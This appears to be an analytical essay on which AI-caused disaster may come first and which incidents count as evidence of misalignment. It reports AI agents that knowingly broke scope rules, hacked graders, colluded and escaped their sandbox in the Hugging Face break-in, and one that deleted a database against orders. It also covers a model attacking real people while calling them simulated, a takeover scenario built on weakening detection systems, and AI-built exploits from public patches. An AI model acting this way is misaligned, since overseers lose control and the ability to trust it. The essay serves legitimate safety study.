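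Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* ranks AI-enhanced weapons using some of the same factors. He considers cyberattacks and biological weapons the most pressing in the near term because AI's contribution is mostly software, they can do great damage, and AI makes them easier to obtain. He expects autonomous drones and automated command later. The laboratory evidence doesn't fit his ranking of biological weapons well, because much of the remaining difficulty is in materials and practical work. Martin also studied existential catastrophes, which would permanently destroy humanity's prospects, and he calls his scores intuition. He rates war as the biggest threat overall, mainly because the ways it could cause enormous destruction are so clear.

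### The chance of coming first

Insurers separate how often disasters happen from how much each one costs. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI with a compound Poisson process, a standard model in which events arrive at random at a steady average rate and each causes a loss of random size. Once we have decided how large an event must be to count, only the arrival rates matter for which disaster comes first.

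Let λᵢ be the hazard rate in domain i. If all the rates are constant and the domains are independent,

P(domain i comes first) = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ₆)

Suppose cyber disasters happen at a rate of 0.30 a year and biological ones at 0.01, leaving aside the other four domains. On any given day, a cyber disaster is then 30 times as likely as a biological one, so whenever the first disaster happens, the chance that it is a cyber disaster is 0.30/0.31, or 97%.

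Rates that change over time complicate the calculation, but the early years still matter most. If biology's rate rose tenfold after five years and the cyber rate stayed the same, biology's chance of coming first would rise only from 3% to about 8%, because there would be a 79% chance that some disaster had already happened by then. A forecast that AI will make bioweapons easy to develop in the 2030s is therefore weak evidence about which disaster comes first, however worrying it is.

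The formula also requires a complete list of domains. Carpenter and colleagues warn that nobody may have imagined many of the risks from AI, and that people tend to infer future dangers only from past ones. In the 2019 survey of researchers that Martin used, the median respondent gave 20% to "other" scenarios beyond the five listed. If a fifth of the total hazard came from unlisted scenarios, cyber's 97% would fall to about 77%.

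### A higher bar can reverse the order

Large disasters are rarer than small ones, but how much rarer depends on the domain. A simple model is that the rate of events at least x times the basic threshold falls as x^(−a). Raising the threshold tenfold makes events about 16 times rarer if a = 1.2, but only twice as rare if a = 0.3.

The next table uses the same two rates as before, with a = 1.2 for cyber and a = 0.3 for biology. All four values are invented.

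| Bar | Cyber events per year | Biological events per year | Cyber first | Biology first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $1 billion | 0.30 | 0.010 | 97% | 3% |
| 500 deaths or $10 billion | 0.019 | 0.0050 | 79% | 21% |
| 5,000 deaths or $100 billion | 0.0012 | 0.0025 | 32% | 68% |

The order reverses at about 44 times the basic threshold, or 2,200 deaths. Two people who disagree about whether cyber or biology will come first could therefore agree on every rate but be thinking of different sizes of disaster.

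Biology's value of a is low because an epidemic that has already killed 50 people can keep growing by itself. Cyber's value may be too high. At least four cyberattacks since 2017 have cost about $1 billion or more: WannaCry, NotPetya, and the thefts from Bybit and Binance. Only NotPetya reached $10 billion, which implies an a of about 0.6. At that value, cyber would still have an 88% probability of coming first at the highest bar. But an estimate from four events is very weak, and the list is probably missing some attacks that cost between $1 billion and $10 billion, which would make the true value higher. The worst worms that Halstead and Righetti consider plausible also cost about $100 billion, so the rate should fall faster as damage approaches that level.

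The threshold also treats 50 deaths and $1 billion as equivalent, which raises the rate for cyber. If we counted only deaths, and only one in 30 cyberattacks costing $1 billion killed 50 people, the cyber rate would fall to 0.01, the same as biology's. More data on ordinary large losses would help to estimate a for cyber, because insurers and companies record many of them. For biology, there may be nothing to observe until an attack happens, so a will have to be estimated from models of epidemics.

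### Why the published figures don't fit the formula

A naive calculation that puts published estimates straight into the formula gives a 99% chance that cyber comes first. Bridgewater's one-in-three chance of an economically destabilizing cyberattack within a year corresponds to a rate of 0.41 per year, which is higher than the probability because a year can contain more than one attack. Biosecurity experts' 0.3% chance of a deadly human-caused epidemic in 2028 corresponds to a rate of 0.003.

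That answer is meaningless because the bars are so different. The bar for the epidemic is 2,000 times the threshold for a serious disaster. To find the rate of smaller biological disasters, we need biology's a:

| Assumed value of a | Implied rate of biological disasters with at least 50 deaths |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.03 a year |
| 0.6 | 0.3 a year |
| 1.2 | 27 a year |

The last row is absurd, since there have been far fewer than 27 biological attacks a year, and the middle row looks much too high. But even the plausible values change the answer a lot. The cyber figure also needs a correction, but nobody can calculate it because Bridgewater's phrase includes no dollar amount.

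Other published figures have different problems. Only part of the 0.3% concerns AI, Halstead and Righetti estimated average losses rather than numbers of events, and the Delphi survey's categories overlap. Forecasters could avoid most of these problems by asking the same people one question per domain, with the same threshold, period and test of causation. A second question with a threshold ten times higher would also show what value of a the respondents assume.

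### Do attackers gain first?

The rate of AI-caused cyber disasters depends heavily on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Many people who expect defenders to win eventually still worry about the next few years. Old software contains a large but limited number of flaws, and AI can find them faster than people can fix them.

For example, suppose a program has 1,000 serious flaws. AI finds 100 a month, and its maintainers can fix 40. After ten months AI has found every flaw, but 600 are still open, and the maintainers need another 15 months to fix them. The program is most exposed at ten months and safe at 25, provided nobody adds new flaws. If the maintainers could fix 100 a month, there would be no dangerous period, so the dispute is largely about how fast maintainers can fix flaws.

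The best evidence for the defenders comes from Mozilla, which fixed about as many Firefox security bugs in April 2026 as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) gives more general reasons for optimism. He argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software, so they can check it with AI before anyone else sees it. He also points out that attackers have had AI tools for deceiving people for several years, but these haven't transformed their operations.

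*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, disagrees, arguing that attackers have stronger incentives to automate than defenders and face fewer obstacles. A criminal can try a new tool the day it comes out, while a water company must first check that an update won't stop its pumps. IAPS notes that many systems go without available fixes for months or years.

The early repair figures mostly support IAPS. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, but the maintainers had fixed only 75, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*. Several maintainers asked the company to slow down. VulnCheck later put the share of fixed flaws at about 4%, which suggests that the backlog has grown, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of flaw.

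Installing fixes is slow too. Verizon's annual report on data breaches tracks flaws that attackers are known to exploit. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports that the median time to fix one rose from 32 to 43 days in the 2026 edition, and that the median organisation had 16 to fix in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The share that organisations fully fixed fell from 38% to 26%, according to Security Boulevard's *The Remediation Paradox* (2026). Multiplying the number of flaws by the share fixed gives a rough estimate of four fixed per organisation in both years. Organisations seem to have fixed about as many flaws as before, while the number they needed to fix grew by nearly half.

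Those figures mostly describe the time before Claude Mythos. In October 2026 Moody's reported a median of 87 days for fixing exploited flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The two medians may come from different kinds of organisation, so they don't prove that repair has slowed further, but together they indicate that organisations typically take one to three months.

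### From fix to attack in hours

Attackers used to need weeks to turn a published fix into an attack. The WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used. The security firm Mandiant found in a 2020 analysis that attackers took a month or more after disclosure to exploit 16 of 25 flaws. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI shortens that time. The Anthropic team gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 Firefox fixes and asked it to work out the flaws behind them. It built eight working attacks, the first in under an hour and the last after about 12 hours. The median fix had taken 19 days to reach users.

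The model also built eight full attacks, at about $2,000 each, from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, although it couldn't see the source code. A typical company on Microsoft's automatic update service takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of its machines and forces a restart on day 11. Xiao and colleagues note that an attacker still has to find targets, deliver the attack and avoid detection. The Firefox test also used only the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, without the defences around it.

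Epoch AI, a research group, later ran a harder test with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how they gave the model fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer, and succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most two days. Firefox now ships updates every week, which is evidently still too slow to prevent such attacks.

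The test also had some encouraging results. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after the researchers had spent around $100,000 on them. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on October 27 after Epoch reported it. The researchers had also spent more than $100,000 building and testing their setup before an attack cost only $1,000. They make no claim about whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

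Both experiments concern software with unusually good maintainers. Industrial controllers and medical devices get fixes much more slowly, because their operators can stop them only at scheduled times or depend on a supplier for updates. Mozilla could therefore be right about browsers even if water companies become less safe. A disaster requires only one large, badly protected target, so the slowest defenders affect the hazard rate more than average defenders do.

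Faster repair carries its own risk. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that Mythos had found, and they see November's outages as a sign that hurried fixes break things. Of those outages, only the NSA's fits this explanation well. But if organisations hurry, some of the hazard will move from cyber disasters to software accidents. For example, if cyber disasters have a rate of 0.30 and software accidents 0.10, moving 0.10 from the first to the second leaves the total unchanged but makes the two equally likely to come first.

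### The open-weight lag

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it. Its developer can't monitor users or withdraw the model, and users can remove its safeguards. The strongest models are closed, meaning their companies control access. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that how long defenders have to prepare therefore depends on how long open models take to catch up.

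| Measured by | Period | Ability | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models released January–September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 3 months |

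Epoch AI's hacking figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and its figures for general ability come from its own *Open-weight models*. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the gap for the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 93 days, as shown in the last row. In these figures, open models lag further behind in hacking than in general ability. It isn't clear that the gap is still closing, because AISI and Epoch AI use different tests.

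AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, against networks with no active defenders, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI warns that its comparison can't predict how quickly open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview made in April.

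One forecast of that catch-up can now be checked. In April the security expert Alex Stamos said that defenders had "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 came out in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that it could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview can, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and gains if people distrust open ones. But GLM-5.3 also proved very capable in Epoch's Firefox test. Judging by its release date and its score on Epoch's hacking index, it would match the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos. Stamos's forecast was roughly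 right, or slightly too early if catching up means fully matching Mythos.

The risk from open models can grow even if their lag behind closed models stays the same. The research group Lyptus measures a model's hacking ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take a human. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models trail by the same 5.7 months. The best open models can therefore handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones can, but both lengths keep doubling.

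A head start of four to seven months protects against attackers who need to discover flaws themselves, but much less against those who wait for a fix and learn the flaw from it. In theory, that is enough time for organisations that take one to three months to install a fix. But maintainers first have to find and repair the flaw, and once they publish the fix, it helps anyone with an open model attack organisations that haven't installed it.

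Lambert (2026) reconsidered the risks in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written in late October after a run of serious flaws that month. He thought the strain on emergency security teams looked like "the system working", because more people were trying to repair the internet, but he expected the rise in flaws to take a long time to level off.

Evidence from the next year could settle much of this. If Verizon's next report, which should cover 2026, shows that organisations are still fully fixing only about four exploited flaws each, repair isn't keeping up. If the stock of old flaws is limited, the number found in products that AI has searched thoroughly since April, such as Firefox, should fall sharply. Epoch could repeat its test on Firefox versions released after October 27, and on Chrome with a stronger open model. If those attacks failed, the optimists' case would be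 much better for browsers. For water and power companies, the most useful figure would be how long their controllers stay exposed after a fix comes out.

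## Which disasters would be evidence of misalignment

Most of the likely candidates for the first serious AI disaster would provide little evidence about whether AI systems are misaligned. If a gang used an obedient agent to black out a city, for example, the blackout would reflect the gang's aims. It would be evidence of misalignment if the agent caused it after its operators had told it to leave the power grid alone.

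How a disaster happened matters much more than its size. July's break-in at Hugging Face did little damage, but it is much better evidence of misalignment than a worm that people designed and released with a model's help, even if the worm caused $10 billion in damage.

### Measuring the evidence

The likelihood ratio is a standard measure of how strongly an event supports a hypothesis. It is the probability of the event if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here, the hypothesis is that today's most capable AI systems are misaligned, in their aims or in the means they use.

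Suppose a government adviser thinks there is a 30% chance that this is true, which is the same as odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Then a terrorist kills 60 people with a chatbot's help. The adviser would have given such an attack a 20% chance if AI systems were well aligned and a 21% chance if they weren't, because a misaligned model might be slightly easier to talk out of its safety rules. The likelihood ratio is 21/20, or 1.05. Multiplying the old odds by the ratio gives the new odds, which convert back into a probability:

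0.43 × 1.05 = 0.45, and 0.45 / 1.45 = 31%

Now suppose that a group of agents had instead killed 60 people by competently defying clear instructions. The adviser would have given this a 10% chance if AI systems were misaligned and a 2% chance if they weren't, so the ratio is 5:

0.43 × 5 = 2.15, and 2.15 / 3.15 = 68%

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ratios. But the adviser should learn much more from the second event than from the first, even though the death toll is the same.

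Two independent events, each with a ratio of 5, would have a combined ratio of 25 and move the adviser from 30% to 91%. But the known incidents aren't independent. The agents of OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were all taking hacking tests without their usual safeguards, so some feature of those tests could explain several incidents at once. A similar break-in by an agent doing ordinary office work would add more evidence than another one from a hacking test.

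### One outcome, four explanations

Imagine that a chain of care homes has put an agent in charge of its heating. During a cold week the agent turns the heating off, and 60 residents die. There are at least four possible explanations:

- The owner ordered the agent to turn the heating off, and it obeyed.
- Faulty sensors reported that the rooms were warm.
- The owner told the agent to cut the heating bill and never mentioned a minimum temperature.
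- The owner told it to keep every room above 18 degrees. The agent worked out that it couldn't do this within its budget, turned the heating off and entered false temperatures in the log.

Investigators could tell these apart using the instructions and logs, the reasoning the model wrote out as it worked, and replays. In a replay, researchers put the same model back into a copy of the situation and change one thing.

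| Explanation | Instructions and logs | Written reasoning | Replay | Illustrative ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed a bad user | Order to turn off the heating | Plans how to carry out the order | Without the order, the heating stays on | 1.05 |
| Made an error | Sensors reported warm rooms | Assumes the rooms are warm | With correct readings, the heating stays on | 1 |
| Had poor instructions | No minimum temperature | Doesn't consider a limit, or is unsure about one | With a clear minimum, the heating stays on | 1.5 |
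| Knew its conduct was unwanted | Clear minimum, false log entries | Mentions the rule and carries on | Heating goes off despite a clear rule and correct readings | 5 or more |

Poor instructions get a ratio above 1 because a well-aligned agent should realise without being told that the residents must not freeze. An agent that misses this may be incompetent, or it may care only about the target it was given.

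Each kind of record can mislead. A model's written reasoning may leave out what led to its choice, agents can falsify logs, and a model may behave better in a replay because it detects that it is being tested. Some records may not exist. If a criminal runs an open-weight model on his own computers, no company has a copy of his instructions.

### The verdict for each domain

In most domains, the likeliest first disaster has a ratio close to 1.

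| Domain | Likeliest first disaster | Illustrative ratio | What would be strong evidence of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Criminals or a government direct an attack | 1–1.05 | The agent attacks something its operators told it to leave alone |
| Biological | Someone follows a model's advice to make a weapon | 1–1.05 | The model knowingly gives well-meaning scientists a dangerous design |
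| Military | Officers trust a mistaken recommendation | 1 | The system hides doubts about a target from its own side |
| Financial | Many trading systems sell at once | 1 | A trading agent knowingly causes a panic that its firm had forbidden |
| Software and control systems | A faulty update or false reading | 1 | A coding agent knows about the fault and conceals it |
| Autonomous agents | Agents go beyond their instructions | 2–10 | The rule was clear, the agents understood it, and they hid what they did from people |

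If an attacker uses an open-weight model without its safeguards, the model does what its user wants, so the attack is almost no evidence of misalignment. If the attacker tricks a closed model trained to refuse such requests, the attack is slightly stronger evidence, but the model may just have been easy to fool. An epidemic would be even harder to classify. Researchers still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and an attacker could split the questions among several models and accounts so that no company saw the whole plan.

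On the public evidence, the strike on Minab was about as likely with an aligned system as with a misaligned one, since Maven passed on an outdated record and people trusted it. Payne's war games aren't much stronger evidence of misalignment. The models deceived their opponents, but the rules allowed it, and a model that deceives an enemy in a game may still be honest with the officers it works for.

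A model could also cause market stress for profit, as the Bank of England's committee feared, which would be more worrying than herding. A firm that told its model only to make money would have given it poor instructions. The disaster would be much stronger evidence of misalignment if the firm had also forbidden manipulation and the model found a way to hide it.

Amazon's coding agent had permission to delete the environment it was working in, so the outage it caused is weak evidence of misalignment. Replit's agent deleted a database after its user had told it to change nothing. That is stronger evidence, but investigators would have to examine the agent's reasoning to tell whether it ignored the instruction or lost track of it.

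### Three readings of the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best test case because investigators had the agents' instructions, their messages to one another and about 1,300 transcripts of their reasoning and actions. People have interpreted it as reward hacking, failed containment, or a more serious kind of misalignment.

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the agents' actions as an unintended byproduct of their attempts to solve the tests. The company's August summary lists four patterns of misalignment that contributed: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents' readiness to adopt one another's goals.

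OpenAI traces some of this to training. In one training run that contributed to the experimental model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and grading code, and training then reinforced the habit. OpenAI also found that an agent meant to recreate a piece of software had instead used an unknown flaw to copy the original. The agent considered whether this was allowed, decided that it only needed to solve the task, and went ahead.

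Reward hacking is itself a form of misalignment, because an agent that knowingly breaks a rule to pass a test is using means its developer didn't want. OpenAI calls the conduct misaligned, but its explanation is only that the models learned to cheat because training rewarded it, and that they had no aim beyond passing the test.

Weak security explains why the agents could get out, but not why they tried. People who blame containment point out that the agents had a route to the internet, impossible tasks and nobody monitoring their reasoning. Better security would have prevented the break-in. But a company can have weak security whether or not its models would exploit it, so failed containment has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as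 agents become more capable.

The best evidence for the more serious reading is that the agents knew they were breaking the rules. Their instructions allowed them to use only one designated flaw per task. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its assignment, and many agents wrote that it wasn't. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one reasoned. Another noted that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

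The researchers also searched the transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human. They found between three and six, none of which did so. One decided that reporting exposed passwords wasn't its task, while others saw no easy way to report anything and didn't look for one.

The agents' motives went beyond their own scores. The investigators had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It listed learning about the grader or gaining access to it as a motive for 97 agents, obtaining passwords or computing infrastructure more generally for 66, and helping other agents for 21. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

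Other findings are evidence against hidden, long-term aims. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in altering the record of their actions, but in the cases the investigators saw, the aim was to fool the automated grader. Agents often tried to get past automated security checks but rarely wrote about hiding from people. They also seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning, even though it would have exposed them. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it.

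Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate two hypotheses. The first is that OpenAI's models would knowingly break rules when they were stuck on a task. The break-in might be 20 times as likely if this is true as if it is false, which would raise someone's confidence in it from 30% to 90%. The second is that the models have lasting aims of their own and would deceive people to pursue them. Most of the agents' conduct also fits a learned habit of cheating, so the ratio here might be only 2, which would raise someone's confidence from 10% to 18%. These numbers are illustrative too, but they show how two people could agree about everything the agents did and still disagree about how alarming it was.

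### Does talk of motives make sense?

Some critics think words like "swarm" and "motive" make ordinary software sound mysterious. *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* (Newport, 2026) describes an agent swarm as a "prompt management strategy", in which a program splits a job into steps and sends each one to a model separately. Newport later added that this is how standard coding tools work and that his description could give the wrong impression of the Hugging Face attack, in which agents that OpenAI had meant to work alone found one another.

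A commenter on Ajeya Cotra's essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* made a better objection, wondering whether "rogue agency" was the best description of a system that was trying very hard to complete a task and found communication and concealment useful. This explanation is close to OpenAI's. It makes the agents easier to understand but no safer, because almost any difficult task could give an agent reasons to hide things.

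Cotra answered the charge of anthropomorphism in *Ajeya Cotra*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview. She accepted that the agents' drives are in many ways alien to ours, but pointed out that they made detailed plans and backup plans for fooling the grader. She thinks training rewarded some of the individual habits, such as leaving messages for other agents, but could not have rewarded the whole plan, because the agents never attacked Hugging Face in training. Before their third visit to OpenAI, the investigators didn't know whether the agents' orders and vetoes were play-acting. After tracing whole projects through the messages, they concluded that much of the coordination was real.

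Cotra said in the interview that her team found no particular evidence for the theory that a hacking test puts a model in a hacker's frame of mind, and that impossible tasks seemed to matter more. In May, an agent working on a biology task had also broken out of its restrictions when it couldn't get what it needed.

Replays could test this theory by giving the same model impossible tasks unrelated to hacking. But OpenAI has locked the experimental model away and told the investigators that not even its own researchers could use it. The records that would best show whether the test or the model was at fault are therefore missing.

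The other records were hard to use as well. The first transcripts OpenAI supplied covered only about 30% of the agents on the message board, and Cotra said the full story emerged only on the third visit. The team used about $400,000 of computing to analyse the material. They worry that GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading, often adopted the agents' point of view and may have made their deception look more innocent than it was.

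### "More than 50% of the way" to a takeover

The most alarming assessment by an investigator is Cotra's own. In her late-August essay, she wrote that compared with the reward hacks of six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing the incident with earlier ones, not estimating the chance of a takeover. The earlier incidents typically involved a single agent that edited a test file or looked up an answer. In July more than 1,000 agents worked together for days, and some gave up their own chance of passing to help the rest.

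On August 30 Cotra added an explanation of how a takeover might happen. Agents would first set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. They would draw newer, more capable models into it and weaken the systems meant to detect it, until they controlled how the company built its next models. By then governments and armies might depend on those models. She expects agents to be capable of the first step within six months, by about the end of February 2027. She calls the later steps plausible but gives no dates or probabilities for them.

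Her measure assumes that we know roughly how far AI would have to progress before a takeover, and nobody does. She also says that July's agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky, which worries her because they could easily have tried harder if they had wanted to fool people rather than a grader. It could equally mean that the incident lacked the most important ingredient of a takeover, a lasting reason to deceive people. The comparison with earlier reward hacks is well supported, but any estimate of how much further there is to go is a guess.

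### What replays of the British test showed

The agents in the three sets of incidents had different instructions. OpenAI's agents had a clear rule and knew they were breaking it. AISI's agents had no instruction to stay off the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic says that in its four incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to real systems.

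Judged only by the instructions the models were given, Anthropic's incidents are the weakest evidence of misalignment, because a well-aligned model could also attack a real computer if its operators had told it that everything was simulated. The evidence is stronger if the model saw signs that the target was real and dismissed them. AISI's case falls in between, and at first the institute didn't know when Mythos 5 had understood that it was acting on the real world.

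AISI could still run Mythos 5, so its researchers replayed the test in simulated copies of the original. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that the model often decided that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but models from other companies behaved similarly.

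These results make an honest mistake less likely. If Mythos 5 had been confused about what was real, it should have given the same wrong answer when the researchers asked it directly, and it often didn't. The model may have used "it's only a simulation" as an excuse for something it was already going to do.

However, the people in the replays were simulated. The model's reasons were bad, but its conclusion happened to be correct, and it may have noticed something about the setting that it never wrote down. A model's answer to a direct question may also differ from what it assumed while working. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence even when a model says it thinks the situation is fake. That is sensible, because in July Mythos 5 made the same argument about people who were real.

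Good behaviour in tests has also become harder to interpret. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test would pass whether or not it was aligned, so its good result would have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

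### How people could misread a disaster

*Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, warns that people may explain a disaster away. If a terrorist made a bioweapon with AI, for example, AI companies might say that the real danger had always been AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build better AI for defence. Or they might say that the terrorist could trick the model only because it wasn't intelligent enough, so the solution is a more intelligent one.

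In that example, the companies would be right that the attack was misuse but wrong to treat it as evidence against misalignment. After an event with a ratio of 1.05, the adviser's estimate should be about 31%, and the attack gives no reason to lower it to 10%.

The supplement also argues that an AI capable of defeating humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first. If this is right, a quiet period is less reassuring than it seems. Suppose misaligned systems had a 50% chance of causing a visible incident in a given year, and aligned ones a 10% chance. A year without incidents would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and would lower the adviser's probability of misalignment from 30% to 19%. But if misaligned systems would hide until they were sure to win, a quiet year would be about equally likely with aligned or misaligned systems, and the adviser's estimate should stay at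 about 30%.

In their August 2025 supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the response to earlier warning signs as a "collective shrug". The reaction to the Hugging Face break-in was stronger. OpenAI paused part of its training, and the AI Kill Switch Act followed within days. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that nobody can do a detailed analysis of why an AI misbehaves. OpenAI did trace some of the behaviour to particular training runs, but finding a pattern in training is still far from knowing what happened inside the model.

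Many people drew other lessons or none. Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's announcement was publicity first and an apology second. When Sam Altman visited Congress, a reporter asked whether Hugging Face had come up, and the answer was "not really", according to notes quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*. The reaction grew after METR and Redwood Research published their 91-page report. Platformer describes astonished messages spreading within hours. The incident had been public for more than a month, but the report added detail about what the agents had thought and done.

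A disaster changes policy on AI only if people notice it, connect it to AI, and want to restrain AI as a result. The most noticeable disasters often fail the other two conditions. An epidemic may carry no sign that AI helped start it, and doctors would probably use AI to fight it. If a hostile government blacked out a city, people would be angry mostly at that government, and companies would sell more AI for defence. An army that wins battles with AI will want more of it. Break-ins by agents are much easier to connect to AI, at least when a company discloses them, but so far nobody has died from one.

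Gradual change is easy to miss too. *Q&A* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, says that people often dismiss early signs of lost control in commercial AI systems as "glitches". It proposes five levels of severity to help officials decide when to act before a crisis. Moving from the third level to the fourth depends on whether people can still reverse the problem, and active concealment by the AI system is one sign that they may be losing that ability.

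Even a huge disaster might not persuade sceptics. In a study by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and colleagues, people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% said they would raise it only to 0.25% after escalating disasters that killed 100,000 people or cost more than $10 billion. They would raise it to 1% if evaluators found a model that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, an increase of about tenfold, compared with about 2.5-fold for the disasters. The disasters may have moved them less partly because they expected governments to respond strongly to the deaths, which would make a later catastrophe less likely.

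People can make the opposite mistake and treat misuse or carelessness as misalignment. The supplement compares this to the American response to September 11, when officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq used a largely unrelated attack to justify doing so. Someone who already wanted to stop AI development could use a blackout caused by criminals in the same way. For the adviser, this would mean treating a ratio of 1.05 as 5 and ending up at 68% with almost no new evidence.

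Wrongly blaming a disaster on misalignment also leads to the wrong repairs. Better-aligned models would not have protected the French freezers that still had their default passwords. Blaming a rogue AI can excuse the people responsible, such as a commander who ignored warnings about old intelligence or a company that left its agents unmonitored. If officials announced that an AI had rebelled and investigators later found that an ordinary gang was responsible, the public would be slower to believe the next warning, even if it were true.

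Governments could make both mistakes less likely by deciding in advance which records companies must keep and share, and with whom. Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to publish as much as it did about the Hugging Face break-in. A rule could require companies to preserve instructions, logs and written reasoning after a serious incident, and to keep the model available for secure replays. Outside researchers could then give the experimental model an impossible task unrelated to hacking, clearly forbid it to leave its test environment, and see whether it tried to leave.
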